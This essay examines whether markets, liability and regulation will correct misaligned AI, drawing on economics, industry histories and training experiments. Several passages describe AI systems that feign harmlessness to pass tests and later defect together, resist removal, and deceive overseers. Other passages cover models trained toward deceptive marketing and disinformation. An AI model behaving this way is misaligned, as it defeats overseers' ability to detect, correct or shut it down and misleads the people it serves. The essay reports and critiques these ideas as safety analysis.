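*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, an essay from the end of the 2010s, argues that people often apply a new method too widely, but soon find out where it stops working and rarely do much harm on the way. It gives the example of George Dantzig, the mathematician who invented a fast method for solving a large class of optimisation problems. Dantzig used the method to plan his own diet on an early computer and told his wife to serve whatever came out. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 stock cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up and ate sensibly.

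The story probably describes most bad uses of software, but vinegar was a very visible fault. If the computer had recommended a pleasant diet slightly short of one vitamin, the Dantzigs might have eaten it for years. One reply to the critique adds that Dantzig's program only gave advice, which he could ignore, whereas people will let AI systems act, and mistakes may do harm before anyone reviews them.

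Another objection in the critique is that there was little sign of the problem even though companies were already using a lot of machine learning. Defenders of Christiano's scenario have two conflicting answers. One is that the scenario requires AI to run most of the economy, so its absence now proves little. The other is that it has already begun, in social media feeds that maximise clicks. Researchers still dispute how much harm those feeds do, so they are weak evidence for either side.

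Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, made a more hopeful objection in a comment on Christiano's essay. The essay seems to assume that human reasoning stays the same while AI improves, but Shah thought it plausible that people would use AI to reason better. For example, an AI system could read every police report and point out that victims had stopped coming forward. The researcher Carl Shulman argued similarly that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo much of the manipulation by earlier systems.

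How much this helps depends on whether people can check the assistance. If an AI system points to missing police reports, someone can count them. If it recommends a new way of running the police because the results will be better in twenty years, people can't check that yet, and they are back in the position of the medieval lord. Better reasoning tools should therefore reveal some hidden faults, but they may help least with the faults that take longest to judge.

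### A theorem about proxies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which pursuing an incomplete proxy must end badly. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility, U, goes up whenever any of them goes up. Resources are limited, so a state of the world, s, is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a function that also goes up with every attribute. Beyond a certain point, more of one attribute therefore means less of another. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

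The person cannot change the world herself, so she has to use a robot. She gives it a proxy that includes only J of the L attributes. The robot raises the proxy as far as it can, and she knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

They apply the model to a website that recommends articles or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero. Utility is then highest, at 20, when the website produces five units of each. But well-being and variety are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue and engagement. It pushes both up to about 7.1 and leaves nothing for the others. The sum of revenue and engagement rises from 10 to 14.1, but utility falls from 20 to 14.1.

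More generally, if the robot's efforts settle on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem shows that the robot will eventually push utility below any given level if two conditions hold. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and for every utility level u, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u must be compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, this means that nobody can keep lowering one attribute forever and make up for it by raising others. Without compactness, the theorem doesn't guarantee this outcome.

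In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth says he thinks this condition is the wrong one, because the outcome depends heavily on how far the omitted attributes can fall. Suppose the website starts with one unit each of revenue and engagement and five each of variety and well-being, for a total of 12. Maximising the proxy eliminates all the variety and well-being but still raises the total to 14.1, so the condition is satisfied and the designers gain. The condition also rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, although proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

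Neth proposes two conditions instead. Under "Minimal Balance", the best possible world has more than the minimum of at least one attribute the proxy omits, so maximising the proxy never leads to the best world. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world in which it fell to the minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then leave people worse off than doing nothing would. Actual Balance plausibly holds for many things that companies do not measure. For example, a chatbot that gave answers without regard for truth would be worse than today's chatbots, however much its users liked it.

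These results are about the long run and don't show how soon problems appear. A company that trains a model for a while and then stops may never get past the stage where the proxy and the real goal improve together. Developers also revise the proxy. A company can change what it measures when customers complain, and a believer in markets would say that this is what markets are for.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their model, changing the proxy can produce real gains. Neth explains that the requirements are demanding. The proxy must always include the attribute that currently matters most and the one that matters least, and the attributes outside it must stay constant. Somebody therefore has to be able to measure every attribute, and people use proxies because they cannot do this.

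Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to pursue the proxy until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better one. People only need to know whether the world is improving, not by how much. But the damage may come late, and people may blame something else for it. Either would stop the correction loop at one of its first two steps, so even in an abstract model, changing the proxy works only as well as people can notice what the old one left out and trace the damage to it.

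### Failures that allow no second attempt

Feedback also needs enough time to work. Some writers, the best known being Eliezer Yudkowsky, argue that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI system is powerful enough for its failure to be irreversible. On this view, engineers could not learn from such a failure as they do from a collapsed bridge, because no one would be left able to make repairs.

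The second part of Christiano's essay describes how such a failure could happen after years of apparently good behaviour. Some AI systems may acquire a tendency to seek influence. As long as people can detect and replace them, the best way for them to gain influence is to be useful and look harmless, so they pass their tests. During a war or a serious cyberattack, many of them might stop cooperating at the same time, when society depended on them too much to switch them off. Christiano adds that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may get no medium-sized ones as a warning.

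Fast progress makes this worse by leaving fewer rounds. In the invented example, two rounds instead of five would leave 20 visible faults and about 19 hidden ones. But slow progress would not help much with the hidden faults, because a company that removes 2% of them each round would need about 34 rounds to remove half. More time helps mainly if people use it to look for faults in better ways.

Christiano has also criticised Yudkowsky for moving between two claims: that people must succeed on the first critical try, and that they can learn nothing useful beforehand. Christiano accepts only the first, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures and test which methods work on them. He thinks the greater difficulty is that nothing forces a company to solve these problems before it builds more powerful systems.

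A comment on Wentworth's essay distinguishes fixing the faults a company happens to see in production from practising on faults that researchers provoke deliberately. The second approach may make a model safe even if the first does not. For instance, researchers might train a model to deceive them and then test whether their methods detect the deception.

I think this is the best answer to Wentworth, but it gives little support to the idea that markets will be enough. Customers do not ask a company to train a deceptive model in a laboratory. Such experiments are dedicated safety work, and the objection explains why that work could succeed where waiting for complaints would not.

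Even with that work, some people who think success is possible do not think it is likely. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) considers whether a careful group of developers could gradually make an imagined AI system properly "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. The system, called Yunna, is about as capable as a thousand very clever people working together, and her developers have trained her to be corrigible, but imperfectly. They control how many copies run, read her reasoning, examine her internal workings and set traps for her.

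The researcher guesses that a sudden jump in Yunna's abilities has a 25% chance of ruining the project, deception a 50% chance, and confusion about what corrigibility means a 70% chance. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11%. A group good enough to avoid one would probably be better than average at avoiding the others, which would raise the figure. The researcher offers these numbers as thinking aloud, mainly to argue against Wentworth's certainty that the attempt would fail.

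Part of the disagreement is about how much people can learn from a model's behaviour. If a student keeps solving new algebra problems while the teacher watches for cheating, it is reasonable to believe she understands algebra. Sceptics reply that this doesn't show why she solves them. She may love algebra or only want the reward, and she knows the teacher is watching. One response is that tests can still provide some evidence about motives, particularly if a model sometimes believes it is unobserved.

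A commenter on the post, apparently Wentworth himself, says that fields with hard-to-measure goals mostly either make no progress or end up faking it. He says market feedback is an exception if a reasonable share of customers can recognise the problems. Many programmers can tell that a coding assistant has deleted their files, but far fewer people can tell that a model's advice on an unfamiliar subject leans slightly towards what they hoped to hear.

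### When the source of the feedback changes

The customers, voters and officials who complain have so far stayed the same while AI improves, but that may change. In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, Clarke (2020) describes five things that could prevent people from giving up AI systems that pursued bad proxies.

Competition can keep a faulty system in use. A police chief who gave up a cheap but biased tool for predicting crime might see reported crime rise, and lose his job. Companies that profit from such systems may also lobby against rules, as Facebook did in 2019, spending $17 million on lobbying the American government. Many people will be better off for a time, so they will disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong. Later, society may depend on the systems too heavily to remove them, and the systems may resist removal. Shah, commenting on Clarke's essay, thought that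 dependence and resistance mattered most. He was less sure about the police example, since people might on reflection prefer a cheap biased tool to expensive biased officers.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because his rivals had them, and trade with the British made the Māori better off at first, so no single purchase was an obvious mistake. But by the time the British turned to confiscation and war, the Māori had lost much of their control over their future.

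Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Economies and governments serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies and governments need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI takes over most of that work, companies and governments will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system ever seizes power. The changes could reinforce one another, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, including the rules that might have limited that power.

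This is a forecast about an economy in which AI does most of the work, and no existing economy is close enough to test it. People might also see the change coming and protect their influence by law. But the forecast undermines an assumption behind ordinary correction, that a company will still have to please the people its faults harm. If a company sold mainly to AI agents buying for other companies, most of its complaints would come from those agents, and they would complain about whatever they had been trained to treat as a fault.

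## What firms are paid to fix: economic theory and earlier industries

For now, most customers of AI companies are people, or businesses run by people, and they can complain or leave. A complaint leads to a repair only if someone at the company thinks the repair is worth the cost, and that depends on how much of the harm the company will have to pay for.

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, is the usual example of a firm leaving a known fault unfixed. Ford's tests showed that the fuel tank could explode in a crash, and a repair would have cost about $11 per car. Ford sold the car without the repair, people died in fires, and a jury later found the company liable. Ford had noticed the fault and traced it to the car, but it lacked the third step in the correction loop, a reason to act.

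### When a repair pays for itself

If everyone knows how dangerous a product is, markets lead companies to invest the right amount in safety, because customers refuse dangerous products or pay less for them. Lawsuits, regulation and the fear of a bad reputation also encourage companies to invest in safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, writing at OpenAI in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), expect these incentives to affect AI companies too, but more weakly than companies in most other industries.

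One reason is external costs, meaning harm to people who neither make nor buy the product. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians, who didn't choose the car. They also endanger the driver, so drivers who protect themselves give pedestrians some protection too. When a court buys an AI tool to predict who will reoffend, defendants suffer from its mistakes and have no similar protection.

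Suppose an AI company knows of a fault that will do an expected $100 million of harm and would cost $20 million to repair. The repair is worthwhile for society. But the company bears only 10% of the harm, through lost sales and legal settlements, and only if someone traces the harm to its model, which happens half the time. The repair would therefore save the company $100 million × 0.1 × 0.5 = $5 million, which is $15 million less than it costs, so the company leaves the fault alone.

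In general, a company that cares only about money will make a repair if

H × s × t > R,

where H is the expected harm, s is the share of traced harm that the company pays for, t is the share that people trace to it, and R is the cost of the repair.

Now suppose courts make the company pay for all the harm that anyone traces to it. The saving rises to $50 million and the company makes the repair. Better tracing alone would not have achieved this, because a company that pays for only 10% of traced harm would save just $10 million even if all $100 million were traced. Full liability would also fall short if people traced only a tenth of the harm, as they might with a hidden fault, because the company would again save only $10 million. Courts can make up for some missed cases by awarding more than the harm done. For example, a company caught half the time would have the right incentive if it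 paid double the harm, but no multiple would work for a fault that nobody ever traces.

Liability also fails when the harm exceeds the company's assets. The same $100 million of expected harm could come from a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. A company with assets of $10 billion can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. Its expected payment is 0.001 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 million, the same as before the courts imposed full liability. The company would need assets of more than $40 billion for the repair to pay for itself.

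| Situation | Company's saving from the repair | Does it make the $20 million repair? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays 10% of traced harm, half traced | $5 million | No |
| Pays 10% of traced harm, all traced | $10 million | No |
| Pays all traced harm, half traced | $50 million | Yes |
| Pays all traced harm, a tenth traced | $10 million | No |
| Pays all traced harm, half traced, but a disaster would exceed its assets | $5 million | No |

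Economists call a company in the last position "judgment-proof". A government could require it to buy insurance, and the insurer might then insist on the repair. But Askell and colleagues point out that a large enough disaster could be too expensive for an insurer as well. The insurer would also have to price the risk of an event that had never happened.

Askell and colleagues assume that companies care only about profit to examine a bad case, but they do not find the assumption plausible. Employees often care a good deal about what their products do to people, so a manager might approve the repair and accept the $15 million loss, though she would find this harder if a competitor had not done the same.

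### When buyers cannot judge quality

Customers can't reward a company for a repair they can't detect. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (American slang for bad cars), Akerlof (1970) showed how badly this can harm a market, with used cars as his example.

Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car could sell at a price that benefits both sides, but buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all of them sell at the same price. If that price is $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on sale is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so buyers won't pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average car left is worth only about $560 to a buyer. At any price, the average car on sale is worth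 less to a buyer than it costs, so no cars are sold.

The market for chatbots has not collapsed like this, because customers can judge much of what they are buying. A programmer, for example, can see whether the code runs. But the market could survive even if the qualities that customers cannot see got worse.

Akerlof describes several ways real markets counter uncertainty about quality. A guarantee makes the seller bear the risk. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by avoiding the brand next time. He notes that American restaurant chains most often appear on highways between cities, where travellers know the brand but not the local restaurants. A licence shows patients that a doctor has reached a certain standard.

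Brands give AI companies a reason to avoid faults that customers will eventually discover, but much less reason to avoid faults that stay hidden. Certification looks more promising, because a few competent examiners could inform millions of buyers. In an online discussion of whether customers would reward alignment, one participant guessed that fewer than 500 people, and perhaps nobody, could check a technical argument that an AI system was aligned. Another replied that everyone else could defer to those few, as people already do with regulatory agencies. Deferring to them would work if they could actually check the argument.

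The comparison with used cars is also imperfect because the owner of a lemon knows the car is faulty, while an AI company may not know about its own model's hidden faults. Such a company is less dishonest than Akerlof's seller, but its customers are no safer. A guarantee would still help, because a company that had to pay for hidden faults would have a reason to look for them.

Customers also put up with faults they can see if the product is good enough in other ways. A participant in the same online discussion admitted switching, like many other customers, to more capable models that lied blatantly. They expected companies to reduce the lying, at least in everyday use, but had become somewhat less confident that consumer pressure would keep misaligned models off the market.

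### Paying an expert you cannot check

Buyers cannot judge the quality of some products even after using them. Economists distinguish search goods, such as clothes, which people can inspect in the shop, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only after drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, where the buyer relies on the seller to judge what the buyer needs. In car repair, a common example, a driver can tell that the engine has stopped rattling, but not whether the mechanic had to replace six parts to stop it.

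Experts do take advantage of this. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) mentions a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family to have one of them.

They also ran an experiment with 936 participants to test what keeps sellers honest. Each buyer had a problem that needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment, but did not know which. The seller knew, and decided which treatment to provide and which to charge for. The expensive treatment always worked, but the cheap one did not help buyers who needed the expensive one.

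In the version with no safeguards, sellers gave the cheap treatment to 53% of the buyers who needed the expensive one, and the market produced only 18% of the possible gains from honest trade. Buyers would have earned more on average by refusing to trade, yet they traded 45% of the time. In the versions where sellers could provide too little treatment, buyers were less likely to trade in the round after a failed treatment (32%) than in the round after a successful one (57%), but many still came back, and sellers continued to cheat.

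When buyers could choose among several sellers, prices fell and trade increased, but the market produced only 13% of the possible gains, not significantly different from before. Letting buyers recognise sellers they had dealt with earlier did not significantly increase the gains either. Requiring sellers to provide a treatment that solved the buyer's problem raised the gains to 84% of the possible total.

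Dulleck and colleagues call this rule liability, but it was stricter than any real law because sellers in the experiment could not break it. A real company may expect to escape a lawsuit or settle it cheaply. The result is therefore strong evidence that a reliably enforced guarantee works, but weaker evidence that courts do.

Competition can also help, and it seems to help most when customers can find out what they got. When buyers could see which treatment they had received, competition roughly doubled the gains, from 16% to 34%. Dulleck and colleagues also describe earlier experiments on experience goods, in which competition improved the market more than reputation did.

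### What a company rewards its own staff for

A company may want to repair hidden faults and still fail to get its employees to do it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Because the employee's attention is limited, a bonus for one task draws attention away from the rest.

One example is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, and to drill pupils in whatever is on the test. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her pupils the answers.

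Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that an employer may do best by paying a fixed wage, even when it can measure part of the job perfectly. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the bonuses should be for other tasks that compete for the same attention. An AI company can count new subscribers and measure benchmark scores, but it can't count the faults that nobody has found. If it pays engineers generously for the scores, it should expect them to spend less time looking for hidden faults, even if nobody has decided that safety doesn't matter.

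They suggest dividing the work. One employee should have the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses for doing them well, and another should have the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker bonuses. For an AI company, this is an argument for a separate team that looks for misalignment and whose pay does not depend on sales or falling complaints. A company that wants both kinds of work done could organise it this way, but one that gains nothing from finding hidden faults may not want the second team.

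### Racing

Competition can also lead companies to cut safety work they would otherwise pay for. Suppose two companies are racing to release a product worth $100 million to the winner. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect $50 million. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance of winning, but it also risks an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an expected cost of $10 million to each company. The company that rushes can then expect $80 million, and the careful one nothing. If both rush, their chances are even again, but the expected cost of accidents doubles to $20 million each, so each can expect $30 million.

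Each company gains by rushing, whatever its competitor does. Both therefore rush, and each ends up $20 million worse off than if both had been careful. A $40 million fine for rushing would make care the better choice in every case, so neither company would have to pay it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyses a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. Additional teams and greater hostility between them can each increase the risk of disaster, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does. Surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about one another. A likely reason is that a team that discovers it is slightly behind can see exactly what it would gain by skimping on safety.

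All this depends on finishing first being an advantage. *Racing to the precipice* assumes that the first system will transform the world, which makes it one. Askell and colleagues are less sure that being first helps. A company that arrives late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some business researchers think latecomers often do better. If that is true of AI, the pressure to rush will be weaker.

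Askell and colleagues also ask why drug companies, which gain a lot by being first, do not race until their medicines are barely safe. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers already make drug companies pay for much more of the harm they cause. On this view, an industry can move past a race to cut safety, and the history of other industries may show how.

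### Self-driving cars

The history of self-driving cars is some of the best evidence for the view that markets and ordinary engineering would correct misaligned AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare four companies. Waymo reportedly has a strong safety culture and introduced its cars cautiously. Cruise was more aggressive and had worse safety results, and Uber's self-driving unit was notoriously lax about safety. Critics often accuse Tesla of using its customers as testers. By 2025 Waymo was ahead, Uber had sold its unit, and Cruise was closing. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety was an important cause of these outcomes.

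Companies developing self-driving cars got feedback quickly. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

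Narayanan and Kapoor call the role of regulation "small but helpful", which seems too modest in Cruise's case. They say that losing its licence was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. The state took Cruise's cars off the road before customers had to notice a problem. California's permits worked much like the adoption filter in their argument, except that a regulator decided which company to trust. Investors then stopped funding Cruise. Four companies is also a small sample, and Waymo had a rich parent company that could afford to wait.

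Car crashes happen in public, and cars record a lot about what they were doing at the time. After a Cruise taxi collided with an emergency vehicle, Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI* pointed out that Cruise's data could show when the taxi detected the vehicle and which other actions it considered. The article expressed much lower expectations of Tesla and more confidence in companies whose systems people can audit in this way.

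A Tesla crash in May 2016 shows how investigators can trace a harm to a system without finding the cause. Joshua Brown was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, when his car hit a lorry at 74 mph, killing him. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, the Florida Highway Patrol blamed the lorry driver, and a federal safety agency then decided that Brown should have been watching the road. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, looked more closely at the technology, and in September 2017 its staff could say that the car had failed to detect the lorry, but not why.

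People investigating a language model face a similar problem, because they can read everything it wrote and still not know what in its training produced the answer. They may also have no obvious incident to start from. When a dangerous robotaxi hurts a few people on a particular street, the state can take it off the road the same week. A model that gives slightly worse advice to millions of people causes no such visible accident, so we can learn little about hidden faults from how quickly robotaxis are corrected.

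### Social media feeds

Social media companies also use AI to choose what people see, and correction has been slow there. Facebook launched its News Feed in 2006. In October 2023 more than 40 American states sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over harm to young users. Two years later researchers still disagreed about the harm.

During those years the market rewarded companies for holding people's attention, and companies responded. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations. A company that made its feed less absorbing would have lost users to one that did not. Most of the pressure for correction came from researchers, campaigners, former employees and state governments, and it is hard to say how much they have corrected.

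The dispute may have lasted so long because the harm is small, or because feeds help some people and hurt others. Even so, in the invented example, a company facing this much uncertainty would expect to pay for very little of any harm it did. AI companies may find it harder to escape blame in some cases, since a chatbot leaves a written record. People suing OpenAI over its GPT-4o model, for example, can point to particular conversations. A record is less useful for showing gradual effects, which no single conversation would reveal.

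### Leaded petrol

Correcting leaded petrol took most of a century, although people had long known that lead was poisonous. American companies began selling it in 1923 because the lead additive stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 several workers who made the additive died of lead poisoning, and the manufacturer suspended sales the following year. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, sales resumed in 1926, and factories handled the additive more carefully.

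That dealt with the visible fault, but the slower harm from exhaust fumes continued. It was much harder to connect a child's difficulties at school with the petrol in passing cars. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that industry had raised the amount of lead in people's bodies far above its natural level. The United States began to reduce lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

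Drivers had little reason to complain about leaded petrol, because their engines ran well and everyone shared the fumes. Carmakers eventually wanted unleaded petrol, largely because lead ruins the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet government limits on other pollutants. Almost all of the correction therefore came from researchers and regulators, and market demand helped only after a regulation had changed what carmakers needed.

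A company also has less financial reason to prevent harm that it will pay for only years later. If it discounts future costs at 10% a year, it treats a $50 million bill due in 20 years as a cost of about $7.4 million today. The AI company in the invented example would then refuse to make its $20 million repair, even under full liability.

A misaligned AI model could be easier to remove than leaded petrol, because a company can withdraw a model within days, whereas old cars stay on the road for many years. But the fault could be harder to find. Chemists knew to look for lead and could measure it in blood, while researchers looking for a hidden fault in an AI model may not know what to measure, and the company may have replaced the model several times before they work it out.

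### Steamboats and airliners

A market can leave a danger uncorrected even when everyone knows about it. Boilers on American steamboats exploded repeatedly in the early nineteenth century and killed passengers by the dozen, so the danger was well known. But passengers could not tell a sound boiler from a weak one, and an owner who paid for a better boiler had trouble proving it. Akerlof described the same problem in the used-car market. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with federal inspectors and compulsory boiler tests.

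Narayanan and Kapoor mention steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation as industries where companies competed by neglecting safety. They say such races end when regulation makes companies bear the costs of poor safety. They also point out that carmakers were not considered responsible for safety in the car's early decades. American road deaths peaked in the 1970s at more than 50,000 a year.

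Airlines have a much stronger commercial reason to be safe, because a crash frightens passengers away from flying. According to Issues in Science and Technology, there would be no commercial airlines if passenger jets were anywhere near as deadly as cars. But engineers also need to know what to repair. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board work out why each plane crashed, and what they learn from one airline's accident can protect passengers on all the others. 2017 was the first year of the jet age in which nobody died in a commercial passenger jet crash.

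This combination of frightened customers, strict regulators and independent investigators is probably the best any industry has managed, but it still sometimes fails. Boeing rushed out its 737 Max to compete with an Airbus aircraft. It added new flight-control software without adequate testing or pilot training, and two crashes within months of each other killed 346 people.

Regulators of steamboats and aircraft also had advantages that AI regulators lack. An inspector in 1852 could fill a boiler with water at well above its working pressure and see whether it held, but nobody has an equally reliable test for hidden misalignment. Aviation became safe over a long series of accidents, as people studied each one and improved other planes. People who fear a single irreversible AI failure do not think the AI industry will have repeated chances to learn in this way, and the history of aviation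 can't show whether they are right.

### What AI companies had reason to do in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

An unconditional pledge commits a company to being careful even when its competitor rushes, which in the racing example leaves the careful company with nothing. Askell and colleagues write that cooperation is more likely when, among other conditions, companies have low exposure, meaning that they lose little if others fail to cooperate. A company that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead, so Anthropic kept the promise only where it would be easiest to keep. OpenAI's training pauses later in 2026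 show that companies sometimes accept delays, but each company was free to decide when its own pause would end.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more collective solution. He wanted AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to coordinate the pace of progress, and he wanted countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same.

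Outside evaluators could help companies trust one another by giving each better evidence that the others were being careful. But if Armstrong and colleagues are right about information, the effect would depend on what the evaluators pass on. Companies might race less if they learned that a competitor was testing its models thoroughly, but more if they learned that it was two months ahead. They would also have to show that they were coordinating on safety and not simply agreeing to compete less, which competition law exists to prevent.

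Governments can avoid some of this difficulty by imposing the same duty on every company. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Since August, the European Commission has been able to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. The rules require makers of the most powerful models to test them and reduce serious risks, and fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

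A $1 million penalty would be too small to make a $20 million repair worthwhile for the company in the invented example. If the company had annual revenue of $20 billion, the largest European fine would be $600 million, and even a one-in-twenty chance of paying it would carry an expected cost of $30 million, more than the repair. Regulators can also impose such a fine before anyone is harmed, when the company still has the money to pay. But they have to discover that the company has neglected its duties, and a company that tests its model conscientiously may still miss a hidden fault.

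## Experiments that train models on customer approval

If customers' choices already made models honest, regulators would have fewer problems to find. When a company trains a model on what people buy, like or rate highly, those people directly influence the model's behaviour. Several research groups have run small versions of this process, mostly with simulated customers, and checked what the models learned besides how to win approval.

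### Competing for buyers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics based on Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches based on congressional candidates' biographies, and social media posts based on news articles. Each task used 1,024 items for training and 1,024 others for testing.

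GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the audience of 20 characters. One example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who is compassionate and would do anything to help her friends. In the sales task, training went like this:

1. The model wrote two pitches for the same product.
2. Each character read both, wrote down some thoughts and chose one product to buy.
3. El and Zou kept the pitch that most characters preferred and trained the model to write more like it.

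In a variation called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the characters' thoughts about the pitches.

The instructions for the sales pitches, speeches and posts all required the model to stay faithful to its source. The sales task, for example, asked for a pitch "while staying true to the provided description". After training, each model competed against the version from before this training, and GPT-4o checked the writing of both for misbehaviour.

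According to El and Zou's summary, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% increase in the candidates' vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist language in their speeches. A 7.5% increase in engagement with the social media posts came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the posts.

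The gains are percentage points above an even split, so a 6.3% increase in sales means the trained model won 56.3% of the choices. The rises in misbehaviour are relative increases, mostly from a low starting rate. Disinformation rose 188.6%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024.

The summary also combines figures from different models. The Llama model that gained 6.3 points in sales became only 5.7% more deceptive. The 14.0% figure comes from the text-feedback version, which gained 5.9 points. In the election task, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the rises in misbehaviour come from Qwen. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

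| Share of outputs with the fault | Model | Before training | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing (sales) | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
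| Disinformation (social media) | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| Harmful encouragement (social media) | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The pattern did not hold for Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while containing less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but hardly sold any better, with gains of 0.1 and 0.5 points.

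### How much the sales and election results show

Some of these changes are too small to mean much on their own. El and Zou ran GPT-4o's check three times on the untrained Llama model's pitches, and it found deception in 1.8% to 2.5% of them. A rise in the average from 2.3% to 2.6% could easily be noise.

The term "disinformation" also suggests something worse than what GPT-4o counted, which was any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That is a real fault, but GPT-4o would also have counted a true figure taken from elsewhere. For populism, it looked for phrases such as "fight for the people", which a model can use without disobeying an instruction to write a compelling speech. A clearer example of misalignment is the trained model that advertised a watch case as silicone,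 although the product description didn't mention silicone and the model was told to stay true to the description.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether each person lived in a city. The models again became more persuasive. Deceptive marketing and populism rose for both models under both training methods, but election disinformation stayed level on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. Across all combinations of model, training method and fault, misbehaviour rose in 18 of 20 cases with the original audience and 13 of 20 with the new one.

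El and Zou conclude that training for competitive success "consistently erodes alignment", but "consistently" is too strong for their results. They also did not train a comparison model on randomly chosen pitches, so it is unclear how much of the change came from the audience's preferences and how much from extra training of any kind. Still, telling the models to stay truthful did not reliably prevent them from becoming less truthful, and deceptive marketing increased with both audiences.

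A seller could copy the method cheaply, since each training run took an hour or two on a single chip. El and Zou also tried it on GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's training service. OpenAI's system rejected the election data under a company rule about elections. No similar rule protected shoppers, and the system let El and Zou train on the sales and social media tasks.

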